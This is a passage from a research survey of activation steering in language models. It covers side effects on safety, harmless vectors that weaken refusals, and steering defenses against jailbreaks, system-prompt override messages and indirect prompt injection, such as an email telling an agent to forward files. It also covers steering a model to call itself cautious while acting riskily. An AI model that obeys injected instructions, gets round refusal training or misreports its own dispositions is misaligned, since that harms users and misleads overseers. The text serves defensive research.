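These figures are best-case results because they use the best layer for each combination. Searching over other settings helped because the models differ internally. The function vector method assumes that a few attention heads carry the task. In GPT-J, an older model, about ten heads are enough, but Mistral 7B needed 128 before the vector had any effect on naming capital cities, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of all its heads. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors.

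The remaining method, DoLa, favors tokens whose predicted probability rises from an earlier layer to the final one, and it adds no vector. On TruthfulQA it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 percent. Of nine other models, it improved one, left five unchanged and made three worse, with Qwen 2 72B falling from 44 to 39 percent.

These results are compatible with the similarity between Llama and Qwen that Tan and colleagues found. Tan and colleagues chose a suitable layer for each model and then compared which behaviors were easy to steer, while Da Silva and colleagues tested whether a whole steering recipe works on a new model. Some behaviors may be easy to steer in most models even if the best layer, heads and strength differ between models.

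### One setting under stress

In deployment, a developer would probably choose a steering strength once and keep it, whatever customers write. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *FaithSteer-BENCH* around this constraint. For each method, they chose the strength that worked best on a set of calibration questions and used it in all later tests. They tested four methods on six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about eight behaviors.

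A steering method has to pass three tests. It must control the model on ordinary questions, and it must keep scores on general benchmarks close to the unsteered model's. It must also hold up when the question is changed, such as by adding a role description before it, translating it into another language, or encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. To pass this third test, the steered model must keep most of its original probability for the target answer under the worst of these changes.

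The table shows the average probability of the target answer on the hallucination questions, with steering by CAA.

| Model | No steering | Steered | Steered, with role description | Steered, in Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

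Encoding the questions in Base64 removed nearly all the control, but this is weak evidence about steering. These small, fairly old models may be unable to read Base64 at all, and guessing between two answers would also score about 0.5. Unsteered scores for the stressed questions would settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include them. Role descriptions lowered the hallucination scores for three of the four models, but raised the steered Llama-2-13B-Chat's score on refusal questions from 0.75 to 0.86.

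For refusal, Ding and colleagues report results on all three gates for CAA and ITI, a probe-based method, on four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate, and only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the third. Whether a method passes depends heavily on where the thresholds are set. CAA raised Gemma-7B's refusal score from 0.42 to 0.58 but still failed the control gate, which also sets requirements for the final score and for consistency across inputs. The stress measure has the opposite weakness, because a method can score well on it by having little effect. On the hallucination questions, steering raised Qwen's score only from 0.46 to 0.52, so a fall to 0.51 in Base64 counts as keeping 98 percent of the steered score.

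### Whether prompts and fine-tuning are more reliable

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun counted how often a prompt or a fine-tuned model moves an input the wrong way, so there is no equivalent figure to compare with the third of inputs that steering moves the wrong way. Prompts are sensitive to wording, so they may also move some inputs the wrong way.

Ostermann and colleagues rated steering as more reliable than prompting, at least on inputs similar to those used to build the steering vector. The results on multiple-choice questions are hard to reconcile with that rating, because steering was unreliable there even though the training and test questions came from the same sets. Steering may be more reliable than prompting for some broad traits in free-form text, but it is not reliable in general, even on familiar inputs.

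Fine-tuning isn't limited to one direction for every input, and tests of weight arithmetic suggest that weight changes also carry over better to new kinds of input. In the most direct comparison with prompting, by Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors fully matched five worked examples in only 28 percent of cases, even after a search. But that comparison uses the prompt as the baseline, so it doesn't measure how much prompts themselves vary. A developer choosing between methods should run all of them on the same inputs and compare both the averages and the number of replies that get worse.

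### One vector that steers for four tasks

Braun's explanation assumes that some behaviors have a clean direction and others don't. Hewitt's experiments from November 2026 raise a more basic doubt about whether a vector that steers well represents what it produces. The experiments test two ideas that usually accompany the linear representation hypothesis. One is that moving further along a direction strengthens the concept. The other is that adding two directions combines their concepts, so that "feedback" plus "informal style" gives informal feedback.

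Hewitt used gradient descent to find a vector *v* that contradicts the first idea. At each of four strengths, *v* makes the model do one of four tasks and none of the others. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. If *v* just represented negativity, a larger strength would make the text more negative, but at the other strengths the model does a different task.

A few neurons are enough to make this possible in principle. Suppose that *x* is how far the activation extends along *v* and that a later layer computes

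max(0, *x* − 1) − 2 max(0, *x* − 2) + max(0, *x* − 3)

The result is zero up to *x* = 1, rises to 1 at *x* = 2, then returns to zero at *x* = 3 and stays there. Whatever this quantity controls is therefore active only between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3. Other neurons could respond to other ranges along the same direction.

Two steering vectors that each work alone can add up to a vector that steers for an unrelated third task. A developer who has tested a formality vector and a brevity vector separately therefore can't be sure what the two will do together.

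Critics might object that these vectors are unnatural because gradient descent searched a high-dimensional space for exactly these odd properties. A difference in means comes from the model's own activations on real text, and may behave more simply. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages or SAE features more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and trained vectors usually steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt also asks critics to define "natural" precisely, and concedes that some definition might exclude the counterexamples.

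One possible criterion for steering is that a steered activation should resemble those the model produces by itself. But ordinary steering can also fail this test. If a text is already formal, adding a difference-in-means vector for formality moves its activations well beyond the data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also showed that increasing the steering strength can make a target word less likely, a milder form of the nonlinearity seen in vectors designed to behave strangely.

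The experiments prove that such directions exist in ordinary language models, but not that they are common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear. The advice to researchers is to evaluate thoroughly rather than assume linearity. A test of a vector is good evidence only for the strength and combination of vectors tested.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The reverse can also happen, with different vectors producing the same behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a proof that behavior alone can't single out one vector. For small changes, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens change roughly in proportion to the steering vector:

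scores(*h* + *sv*) ≈ scores(*h*) + *sJv*

The matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, describes how sensitive each token's score is to each number in the activation *h*. If some direction *z* has no effect on any score, then *Jz* = 0 and

*J*(*v* + *z*) = *Jv* + *Jz* = *Jv*

so *v* and *v* + *z* steer identically. Since *z* can have any length, infinitely many vectors do the same job.

Suppose the later layers of the toy model did not use the third number of the activation, which tracks complaints. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 7) would then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.58. Someone who inspected the second vector might conclude that it represented formal complaints, even though it only made the text formal.

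The algebra is correct, but real models may not meet its conditions exactly. *J* has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, so every direction may have some effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have very little effect, which would make the vectors nearly equivalent rather than exactly equivalent. *J* also changes with the input, so two vectors are equivalent everywhere only if the difference between them has no effect on any input.

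Their experiments give weaker support than they claim. They steered two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and then added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. Automatic classifiers found that this made little difference to how strongly the texts showed the trait. But the added vector had a length of 1, and they did not scale the steering vector to match, so the added vector may have been small relative to the steering vector.

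In a separate test, the steering vector *v* and the perpendicular vector *z* had the same length, *L*. Adding *z* to *v* changed the model's token scores by 54 to 105 percent as much as the original steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing *v* with a random vector changed the scores even more, but geometry alone would predict this. Two perpendicular vectors of length *L* are √2 × *L* apart, while *v* and *v* + *z* are only *L* apart, a ratio of 0.71. The measured ratios of score changes were 0.67 to 0.73 on Qwen. They were lower on Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that the model partly ignores the added direction.

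Other results support the general conclusion without relying on exact equivalence. In Braun's comparison of training prompts, vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet steered about equally well on average. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the SAE features for the same concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time, no more often than by chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behavior and were almost perpendicular to the matching features. Perhaps the vectors don't represent the concepts, or perhaps the features or their labels don't, as Jørgensen and Hansen's criticism of AxBench's labels suggests.

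### What a model says and what it does

If several directions can produce a behavior, they may produce different parts of it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether one vector could change both how a model describes its appetite for risk and how it acts. They measured its actions with two games from psychology. In one, the player turns over cards to earn points but risks a losing card, and in the other, the player inflates a balloon that may burst. They measured how the model describes itself with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks.

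Kocielnik and colleagues made steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups, and added them to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They applied each vector at the same layers and strength in the games and the questionnaires. The table gives the median effect, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. They count an effect as real if it exceeds 3.5 standard deviations.

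| Source of the vector | Choices in games | Answers to questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own riskier and safer choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors made from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves but had no detectable effect on their play in any of 40 tests. Vectors made from the models' own choices did the reverse. Steering more strongly did not make either kind of vector reliably change both.

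Only the vectors from instructions seemed to work on both games, and their effect depended largely on surface cues. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so its vector could encode large quantities. When the researchers removed 12 directions for cues of this kind, the vectors from instructions kept only 32 percent of their effect on the games, too little to distinguish them from random vectors. The vectors from the models' own choices kept 74 percent. But a vector from one game had only 7 percent of its effect on the other, so these were not general risk-taking vectors either.

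The two kinds of vector are nearly perpendicular, so it is possible to control speech and action separately. With *B* for a vector that changes choices and *S* for one that changes answers, both scaled to length 1, Kocielnik and colleagues steered with

(1 − β)*B* + β*S* or (1 − β)*B* − β*S*

and tried values of β from 0.3 to 0.7. The first combination moved choices and answers in the same direction 91 percent of the time. The second moved them in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. A model steered this way can describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

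The study tested one trait in fairly small models and measured each decision by the probabilities of single answers, so its findings may not apply to an agent working through a long task. The split is probably not specific to steering, because the methods ranked in a similar order when the researchers used prompts instead of vectors.

### Reading a working vector as a concept

A successful steering test supports only the claim that adding this vector, at this strength and on inputs like these, makes the measured behavior more common. That may be enough for a shop that wants formal replies. If the replies become formal and nothing else gets worse, it doesn't matter to the shop whether the vector is the model's own representation of formality.

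This distinction matters when researchers use the vector as evidence about the model. A researcher might find a vector that makes a model describe itself as honest, label it "honesty", and take a high reading along it as a sign that the model is telling the truth. That inference can be wrong because, as the risk-taking results show, a vector can change every self-description without changing behavior. A better test would measure the trait in at least two unrelated ways, compare the vector with random ones of the same length, and check that the effect remains when surface cues are removed.

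Ablation seems to offer stronger evidence because it tests whether the model needs a direction, not just whether it responds to one, but its results are also easy to misread. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the 12 directions for surface cues from the models' activations during the questionnaires, steering lost practically all its effect. Removing 12 random directions changed almost nothing. The steering may have worked through those cues, but removing their directions also changed the unsteered models' answers, so the removal may simply have damaged the models' ability to answer a questionnaire.

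## What else changes when a model is steered

Steering a chatbot toward one trait, such as formality, should ideally leave the rest of its replies unchanged, but fluency is usually the first thing to suffer. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four small models toward ten simple topics and measured the size of each change relative to the activation's length. When a yoga vector moved activations by 0.6 times their length, Gemma-2-2B wrote repetitive but readable sentences about practicing yoga. At 1.3 times their length, it began a sentence about a beginner class and then repeated the word "initially" until the text ended. The text was no longer fluent and no longer mentioned yoga. Prompting the model for the topic generally did less damage than changing its activations.

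According to *A Coin Flip Per Token*, the damage occurs because strong or repeated steering moves activations away from the lengths and directions the model normally produces.

Steering can also make a model less capable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the strongest CAA steering that keeps this loss within a set limit. Raj tested seven behaviors on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured capability on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. A steering strength passed only if the pessimistic end of a 95 percent confidence interval stayed within the limit on every benchmark. Raj then tested each setting, unchanged, on new questions, where it had to change the behavior as intended and stay within the limit again.

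With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5 percent of the settings passed, compared with 72.7 percent at 3 points and 76.8 percent at 5 points. The first figure may be low partly because the tests were small. If steering changed 4 percent of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, accuracy would stay the same, but the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy would still be about −1 point.

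The change in behavior carried over to new questions much more reliably than the limit on damage did. Settings that passed could also weaken abilities that the three benchmarks don't cover. Raj checked grade-school math and how well the model predicted ordinary text.

### Side effects across nine areas of safety

Tests of ability can miss changes in how a model treats people. Siu and colleagues built SteeringSafety, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, to test for a wider range of changes. It uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behavior, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgment.

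The study tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two ablate a difference in means, and the other three add vectors found by CAA, PCA or LAT. The main experiments steered the models to reduce bias, hallucination or refusal. Reducing refusal tests how easily steering can break a model's safety training, so the refusal results don't describe steering that tries to make a model safer.

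If *y* is a model's score on a dataset before steering and *y*′ is its score afterward, both between 0 and 1, the two main measures are

effectiveness = average of (*y*′ − *y*)/(1 − *y*) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (*y*′ − *y*)² over all other datasets)

If steering raises a target score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If three other scores change by −0.3, 0.1 and 0, the entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, √(0.1/3), or about 0.18. Squaring the changes prevents gains from canceling losses and gives large changes more weight, but the result doesn't show whether a change was good or bad. Siu and colleagues therefore separated harmful changes from beneficial ones, leaving out political views. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and the rest were zero. The harmful changes made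 up 84.3 percent of the squared total, so they tended to be larger.

The table gives the entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods.

| What changed | When reducing refusal | When reducing hallucination | When reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behavior | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
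| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning barely changed, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have concluded that the steering was safe. Social behavior changed most when the target was refusal. Social behavior here includes flattering users, favoring the model maker's products, posing as a person and trying to prolong conversations. In the worst case, a score for social behavior fell by 76 points. An automatic judge scored these behaviors. It agrees with human raters less on them than on refusal, so Siu and colleagues treat the results as trends rather than exact measurements.

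Steering also shifted the models' political views, which a developer would have little reason to check. Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. The largest shifts were 28 points to the left and 25 points to the right.

Side effects also depended on the method. On Llama, PCA and CAA both reduced made-up facts, but PCA also reduced answers that contradict a given text, while CAA increased them. In a separate experiment, Siu and colleagues steered Llama toward better moral judgment, and two of the methods succeeded but also made the model more biased.

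Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition, the overlap between concepts' directions, may cause these side effects, but simple overlap can't be the whole explanation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the side effects. Similarity is symmetrical, so it can't explain the many side effects that aren't. For example, steering toward one behavior can strengthen a second, even though steering toward the second weakens the first. The paper also reports a way to forecast, before any steering, which behaviors will change most and in which direction.

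### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

A company might want its model to stop refusing innocent questions, or to reply in JSON, a format that other software can read. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made a vector for each purpose from harmless data. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 ordinary instructions with the opening of a refusal and of a helpful reply, then used PCA to find the direction between them. For the JSON vector, they averaged the difference between 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

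Both vectors had their intended effect, and both also made the models refuse harmful requests less often. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the unsteered model, followed by the figure for the steered one.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals, compliance vector | 9% → 6% | 2% → 0% | 18% → 1% |
| Valid JSON, JSON vector | 61% → 74% | 63% → 69% | 69% → 81% |
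| Refusals of harmful requests, compliance vector | 90% → 83% | 86% → 30% | 90% → 68% |
| Refusals of harmful requests, JSON vector | 90% → 86% | 86% → 83% | 90% → 85% |

The measured size of the harm depends on which automatic judge is used to count refusals. The unsteered Llama-3 refused 86 percent of the harmful requests according to the first judge, but only 25 percent according to the second. Both vectors reduced refusals in all three models under either judge.

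Xiong and colleagues also measured the attack success rate on another set of 400 harmful requests. When they sent the requests unchanged, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's rate from 2 to 38.5 percent, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's from 0 to 11.5 percent. They then used a program that keeps rewording a request to try to get the model to comply. The program's success rate against Llama-2 was 77 percent without steering, 89 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the compliance vector.

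The data was harmless, but the compliance vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, and nothing in the data distinguishes good reasons to refuse from bad ones. This makes the compliance result less surprising. The JSON result is more worrying because the format of a reply has no obvious connection with safety.

Xiong and colleagues think the connection lies in the first few tokens. They split the probability of a reply into two parts:

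*P*(reply | request) = *P*(opening | request) × *P*(rest | request, opening)

Earlier research suggests that safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. A refusal tends to start with a word such as "Sorry", and the model then continues refusing. A JSON object starts with a curly bracket, so steering toward JSON makes "Sorry" less likely, and a model that has begun a JSON object tends to finish it. Consistent with this, steering with either vector changed the token probabilities most at the start of the reply, and the difference soon fell and leveled off.

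If steering a model toward JSON weakens refusals by changing how its replies begin, a written instruction to use JSON might weaken them too. Xiong and colleagues compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so their results don't show that steering is more dangerous than a written formatting instruction.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

A vector's effect on refusals may also depend on its direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent each model 100 harmful requests, either unchanged or inserted into one of two fixed templates that reword them. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

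The names of the traits did not reliably predict how steering would affect compliance. Steering toward openness generally made models comply more, as one might expect, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made them comply less. The vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, was a better predictor. Vectors that pointed against this direction raised the attack success rate, and vectors that pointed along it lowered the rate. With one of the templates, the similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest, where it explained 2 percent.

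This seems to conflict with the finding that similarity explains at most 23 percent of side effects. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues tried several candidate refusal directions and kept the one that controlled refusals best. A direction chosen for its effect should predict effects better than one computed from examples alone.

Vectors that increase refusals can make a model less useful as well as safer. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

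Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this kind of overlap. In the Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a given difference in similarity to the refusal direction had a larger effect as size increased. The average change in attack success rate, counting rises and falls alike, gives a less tidy picture:

| Qwen2.5 model | Requests unchanged | First template | Second template |
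|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 7 billion | 2.9 points | 13.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 14 billion | 3.3 points | 20.6 points | 15.6 points |
| 32 billion | 2.2 points | 12.7 points | 17.9 points |

Steering did not affect larger models more when the requests were unchanged. With the templates, it affected the smallest model far less than the others, but the largest was not consistently the most affected. Larger size does not clearly protect a model, although larger models in the summarization tests by Braun and colleagues stayed coherent at higher steering strengths.

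### Side effects of prompts and fine-tuning

Changing the weights can erode safety training as well. Xiong and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can make it less safe. They also cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that training on preferences between replies sometimes made a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even though the goal was to make it refuse them. The studies used different models and tests, so we can't tell from them whether steering or fine-tuning does more harm.

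*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison. It tested 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models, and scored side effects as the unweighted average of the losses on 11 measures of fluency, ability, bias, truthfulness and refusal. No activation steering method expressed the desired concept more strongly than prompting without larger side effects. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

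The table shows part of this trade-off for the 2-billion-parameter model. All three scores run from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model's scores.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
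| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Full fine-tuning reduced the relevance of replies more than any steering method in the table, though Yang and colleagues tested it on fewer concepts. Difference in means had the worst trade-off, with a loss of fluency almost as large as its gain in the concept. When the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, its gain stayed the same, but its losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. Prompting's loss of relevance rose to only 0.20, and its fluency hardly changed. A developer who tests a steering vector only in English may therefore underestimate the damage in other languages.

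Weak steering occasionally improved unrelated scores. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so they came from the vector's direction rather than from just any small disturbance.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to steer less. The filter that Siu and colleagues apply to next-token probabilities often cut side effects by more than half, though it also made steering less effective. It checks only the first token of a reply, so it can't detect, for example, that a model has become more flattering. Even with the filter, steering against refusal substantially changed social behavior. Raj's limits have a similar weakness because they protect only the abilities that the chosen benchmarks measure.

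*A Coin Flip Per Token* limits an activation's length and component, which protects fluency in particular. Tests with and without these limits showed a consistent and sizable benefit. The limits keep activations closer to normal but don't stop a steering vector from affecting other concepts.

Conditional steering, which acts only when an activation passes a test, often balances effectiveness and side effects better than the filter does. When Siu and colleagues steered against refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added only minor side effects. It did worse for bias, because the questions resembled ordinary instructions and the test often triggered steering when it shouldn't have. When they used it to stop Llama from contradicting a given text,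 the model still became much more biased and complied with more harmful requests.

A badly placed threshold can reduce even a large model's general abilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty with a method that relies on a threshold between honest and dishonest activations. Neutral text fell on the dishonest side, so the method steered harmless inputs too strongly, and accuracy on MMLU dropped by 16 points. Steering the same model toward compassion with the same method largely preserved its abilities.

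Developers can also change the vector itself. Xiong and colleagues made a new compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested it on Llama-3-8B:

| | No steering | Original compliance vector | Vector from mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Attack success rate, requests unchanged | 4% | 36% | 5% |
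| Attack success rate, automated rewording | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The mixed data removed nearly all the harm and halved the benefit, but the original benefit was only 2 percentage points. Gemma-7B would be a much better test of how much benefit the mixed data removes, because the original vector cut needless refusals there from 18 to 1 percent. Since a fixed vector shifts harmless and harmful requests equally, the new vector may do less harm partly because it pushes the model less toward compliance in general.

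Li and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from each steering vector instead of from the model's activations. This requires no new data, but it typically reduced the effect on attack success rates by only 15 to 25 percent. They suggest the reduction was small because refusal may involve several directions, so removing one leaves the others, and because later layers may recreate the removed component.

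The most thorough remedy is to train the model so that steering barely changes its outputs on harmless requests. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland and colleagues do this first and then steer the trained model. This gives up one of steering's main advantages, which is that it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a developer who changes the steering vector may have to train again. Like the filter, this method suits only behaviors that ordinary requests shouldn't trigger, so a shop couldn't use it to control how formal the model's replies are.

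## How steering holds up against attackers

A developer can test a steered model for accidental side effects before releasing it. Attackers are harder to test for because they change their approach when it fails. How well a safeguard works depends mostly on what the attacker can access. Most attackers can only send text to a model that someone else runs. Some might use a service that lets customers read or change activations, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights.

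### Overriding a rule with text

One early attraction of steering was that users can't cancel it with a message, as they can a system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts. They used either a prompt or a RePS vector at negative strength to suppress the forbidden content, then sent messages telling the model to disregard its system prompt. A single score from 0 to 2 combines how well the model avoided the forbidden content, followed the rest of the request and wrote fluently.

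| Model | Prompt before the user's message | Prompt after the user's message | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.952 (layer 20), 0.518 (layer 31) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

The prompts became less effective as the models grew. Wu, Yu and colleagues explain that larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Steering held up better, though on Gemma-2-9B the vector at the later layer scored slightly below the better prompt.

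A second attack filled the message with example exchanges that broke the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, steering did much better than a prompt placed before the message and about as well as one placed after it. Wording from the prompt placed after the message also tended to leak into the reply.

Without an attack, prompting suppresses content better than steering, scoring 1.258 to steering's 1.031 on Gemma-3-27B with a different set of concepts. *On representation steering* cites the RePS results to argue for steering when suppression must be dependable. That is a broad conclusion from 20 rules, none about harmful requests. The attacks were also designed to defeat a prompt, and nobody adapted them to the vector.

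### Instructions hidden in emails and web pages

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests steering against attackers who adapt. An AI agent that reads a user's email may find a message saying "forward these files to this address" and obey it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The method computes the difference between the model's mean activations when it follows such an instruction and when it resists. While the agent reads its input, the software subtracts this direction from the activations at every token of retrieved content, then restores each activation's original length. The steering is always on, so it doesn't rely on a detector that attackers could fool.

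On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, attacks succeeded 10 to 49 percent of the time against five undefended models and 0.6 to 8 percent of the time with steering. The steered agents kept 93 to 100 percent of their normal task performance. Russinovich then used a program that rewrites each attack based on the defended agent's behavior. After six rounds, its attacks succeeded 67 percent of the time against an undefended gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 17.5 percent of the time with steering. Defenses that only added instructions to the prompt largely stopped working.

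Steering was much weaker against a subtler attack, in which the agent takes the action the user wanted but with a detail the attacker chose, such as a different recipient. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of this attack on each of 18 test cases. The table compares steering to a prompt that marks retrieved text as data, and to SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions.

| Defense of gpt-oss-20b | Standard AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Cases where any of the 24 wordings worked | Share of all attempts that worked |
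|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 18 of 18 | 71% |
| Prompt that marks retrieved text | 42% | 18 of 18 | 60% |
| Steering | 9% | 13 of 18 | 30% |
| SecAlign fine-tune | – | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

Steering seems to fail here because of where the model makes the decision. Probes could detect the choice of detail only once the model was writing the detail into its action, not while it was reading the retrieved text. Steering during the reply didn't fix the problem either. SecAlign's result is impressive, but its training included similar kinds of wording. Against the program that rewrites attacks, SecAlign and steering did about equally well.

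### Stopping jailbreaks without ruining other answers

Jailbreaks are messages that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Developers can defend against them by steering the model's activations toward refusal. *FineSteer* (2026) measured how much several such defenses harm ordinary answers from Llama-3.1-8B. XSTest, the first test in the table, checks whether a model answers safe questions that resemble dangerous ones.

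| Defense | Safe questions answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 51% | 87% |
| BiPO, always on | 8.4% | 3% | 16% |
| TruthFlow, always on | 66.4% | 28% | 74% |
| AlphaSteer, conditional | 88.0% | 55% | 91% |
| FineSteer, conditional | 90.6% | 52% | 89% |

Many newer defenses therefore adjust the steering to the input. *TERM* (2026) describes AdaSteer, which sets the steering strength according to how far the input's activation extends along two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness. Such methods can fail when a harmful request is disguised so well that its activations don't reveal the harm. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that harmful requests with a jailbreak added overlap with harmless ones in activation space, which helps explain why vectors meant to reduce needless refusals also weaken resistance to jailbreaks.

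Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to keep the model in its usual role instead of detecting harm. Many jailbreaks ask a model to play a character who would comply. The researchers had models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each. Subtracting the average over all characters from the average for the model's normal replies gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. With *v* as this direction at length 1, their method, activation capping, changes an activation *h* to

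*h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest component allowed. If τ is 3 and the activation's component is 1, the software adds 2 units. If the component is 5, it changes nothing. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded, which is close to the average for normal replies, and capped several layers at once.

In a test of 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character, three models without capping gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when asked the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and did not lower scores for instruction following, general knowledge, math or emotional intelligence.

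A 60 percent reduction from rates this high leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working. The result may also somewhat overstate the method's effect, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used to evaluate it. They did not test the cap against attackers who adapt to it, or on frontier or reasoning models, and they describe using the method in real products as an open challenge.

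Capping may also help when nobody is attacking. In simulated conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, the models drifted from the assistant role. When Lu and colleagues replayed a few of these conversations with capping, the models stopped encouraging delusions and social isolation.

### Training a model's activations to resist attack

A developer can also fine-tune a model to change its activations, which builds the protection into the weights. Two methods from 2024 established this approach. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model to redirect the activations that used to produce harmful answers, while trying to preserve its ordinary behavior. The redirected activation vectors are often much longer than the originals, so a monitor can detect the redirection.

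*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) simulates an attacker who can steer. It treats the model as two parts, *f*, which turns the input *x* into activations, and *g*, which turns activations into a reply. During training, an optimizer looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful reply likely. The model then adjusts its weights θ to reduce

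*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*)

where *L* measures how improbable the safe reply *y* is. The model thus learns to give the safe reply even when something is pushing its activations toward the harmful one.

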